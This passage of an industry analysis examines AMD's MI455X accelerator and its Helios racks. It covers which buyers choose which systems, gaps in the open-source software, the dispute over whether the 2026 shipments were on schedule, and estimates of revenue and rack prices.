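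| Buyers with their own data centers choose eight-GPU servers | Companies with ordinary server rooms | Meta |
| States choose the MI430X | The four supercomputers | HUMAIN, the TCS plan |
| The workload decides the chip | The supercomputers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta's two teams | None of the named orders |

Location is the weakest predictor of which model suits a customer. The power and cooling in a building matter much more than who owns it. Meta runs its own models in its own buildings, so it would usually be defined as an on-premises user, but it has almost nothing in common with a hospital that has one server room. A single company can also fall into several categories. AMD says AT&T uses AMD technology in the cloud, on-premises and on networks cut off from the outside.

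Workload is the best predictor of which chip a buyer chooses. Buyers who need fast 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) choose the MI430X, those who run large language models choose the MI455X, and Meta's recommendation teams ordered a different chip. This pattern is to be expected, however, because AMD designed the chips around these workloads, and a laboratory that needs FP64 could hardly choose the MI455X. There are also few orders to check the pattern against.

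Workload mostly determines the arithmetic a buyer needs, but it predicts the choice of system less well. A company with 300 employees may run the same kind of language model as Anthropic, but it won't buy a 245-kilowatt rack to do so. Its choice of system, including the number of accelerators, depends on the amount of work and the available power. It can choose an older MI355X server, a few MI350P cards or a rented share of someone else's Helios.

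Software is another reason the first buyers are so large. In July AMD said that the main open-source programs for running AI models already worked on the MI455X. Shan and colleagues found that these programs lacked important features, including expert parallelism across many GPUs, which is the main benefit of a 72-GPU rack. AMD's statement can still be true, since a program can run on a chip without using it well.

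Anthropic can work around such gaps. Its head of compute, Tom Brown, described using the company's Claude model over a weekend to get its internal inference software running on AMD hardware. AMD and Anthropic have also agreed to use Claude to improve AMD's software over several years. An ordinary business would probably wait for the open-source versions to mature. Unfinished software may therefore be partly why orders are concentrated among AI laboratories, and smaller buyers could become more common as the software improves.

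### The dispute over the schedule

In November 2025 AMD promised Helios systems from the third quarter of 2026. Early in 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that AMD would make the MI455X only in low volume in the second half of the year and that mass production would slip into 2027. AMD's head of software development, Anush Elangovan, replied on social media: "BS. Right on target for H2 2026."

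Killian (2026) pointed out in *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch Is Total* that the two sides did not necessarily contradict each other. Elangovan had promised "shipments", which can mean anything from a few test samples to thousands of finished racks. SemiAnalysis also expected some production in 2026 but forecast a delay in large volumes.

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
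|---|---|
| 5 May | AMD has begun sending samples to its main customers. It expects initial volume in the third quarter and a large increase in the fourth. |
| 23 July | AMD launches the MI455X and says Helios is in production. Meta is testing its workloads on the racks. |
| 25 July | Shan and colleagues report slow rack production and unreliable scale-up wiring. |
| 3 November | Su says that AMD began shipping the MI455X "in volume" in the third quarter, and that five customers have their first Helios racks online. |
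| Fourth quarter | AMD expects deliveries to rise substantially as HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others start shipping systems. |

Kovar identifies the five customers as Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Su said the customers were running their latest models on the racks, so the racks were more than samples. AMD therefore kept its promise to ship in the second half of 2026, and Elangovan was right on that point.

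How much AMD shipped is less clear. "In volume" has no fixed meaning, and a customer's first delivery could be only a few racks. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*, cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems in November. Wheatley writes that Meta's first "Helion" racks were already running. Helion is AMD's new CPU-only rack, but the article probably means Helios, since Su had named Meta among Helios users.

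AMD's revenue gives a rough idea of how many Helios racks it has sold. Data-center revenue rose by about $1.8 billion from the second quarter to the third. If all of that increase had come from Helios at about $5.25 million per rack, AMD would have sold around 350 racks, drawing 85 megawatts in total. AMD expects total revenue to rise by a further $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter. If Helios accounted for that increase too, sales over the two quarters would total about 1,400 racks, or a third of a gigawatt.

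The real number of racks could be lower, because server CPU sales were also growing quickly. It could be higher, because AMD probably receives less than the list price of a rack that another company assembles, and sales of its older accelerators may have fallen. But even twice the estimate would be fewer than the 4,100 racks in OpenAI's first gigawatt.

Most of the volume was therefore always likely to come in 2027, which is consistent with AMD's plans. OpenAI expected to start using Helios in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to speed up its deployments throughout 2027. In November an analyst asked Su about roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments planned for 2027, or up to 880,000 accelerators at Helios's power consumption. Su replied that AMD already knew which data centers the GPUs would go to.

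SemiAnalysis was right that 2026 would begin with limited deliveries. Its forecast for mass production could not yet be judged in early December, because the fourth quarter had not ended, and the verdict also depends on what counts as "mass". A few hundred racks per quarter would be a large output for a new and complicated machine, but small compared with the orders. In July, Shan and colleagues still expected Nvidia's Vera Rubin to reach large-scale use before Helios, despite Vera Rubin's own delays.

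### Revenue and rack prices

AMD's data-center business had revenue of $8.546 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97% from a year earlier, and an operating profit of $2.882 billion, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). AMD attributed the growth to demand for its EPYC server CPUs and the launch of the MI450 series. TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) notes that the revenue figure combines both product lines. It also includes older accelerators such as the MI355X, so nobody outside AMD can use it to work out how much the MI455X earned or to compare the segments. The MI430X, due in 2027, presumably contributed little.

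The growth rates do set an upper limit on Instinct's revenue. Su said that server sales to both cloud and enterprise customers had more than doubled. The whole data-center business grew by 97%, so the rest of it, which is mostly Instinct, must have grown by less than 97%. If Instinct made up half of the business's $4.3 billion in revenue a year earlier, Instinct's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was less than $4.3 billion.

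The overall growth also does not prove that Helios had a large effect. Before it began shipping the MI455X in volume, AMD (2026) had reported in its second-quarter results that data-center revenue more than doubled.

AMD's fourth-quarter forecast is consistent with a larger contribution from Helios. The company expects revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 55%, down from 56%. These figures imply a margin of about 51% on the additional revenue. In May, AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said the MI450 series would have a lower gross margin than the company average. The new Venice CPUs are reaching customers in the same quarter, so the lower margin doesn't show how many racks AMD expects to sell.

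*AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too* (Wang, 2026) reports that Su told analysts in August that an estimate of roughly $30 billion in Instinct revenue for 2027 might be too low. In November, Su forecast that AMD's total revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that data centers would provide about 80% of that revenue. If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, this implies at least $75 billion from data centers in 2027, again counting CPUs and accelerators together.

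These forecasts can also be used to check the price of a rack. AMD has not published a price, and NAND Research gives a reported list price of $5 million to $5.5 million, which large customers are unlikely to pay. At that price, the racks in one gigawatt would cost $20 billion to $22 billion. Revenue of $30 billion from 3 gigawatts would be only $10 billion per gigawatt, about half as much.

Su's remark suggests that the true figure is higher, but several things could explain a gap. The 3 gigawatts may include cooling, other companies make and sell parts of the rack, large buyers get discounts, and Meta's chip has half the silicon. The list price is therefore a better guide to what a small cloud company would pay than to what AMD earns from OpenAI.

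Shan and colleagues also estimate that the network between racks costs about $8,000 per GPU, or $576,000 per rack of 72. They put the copper cabling for the scale-up network at $68,928 per rack, little more than 1% of the list price.
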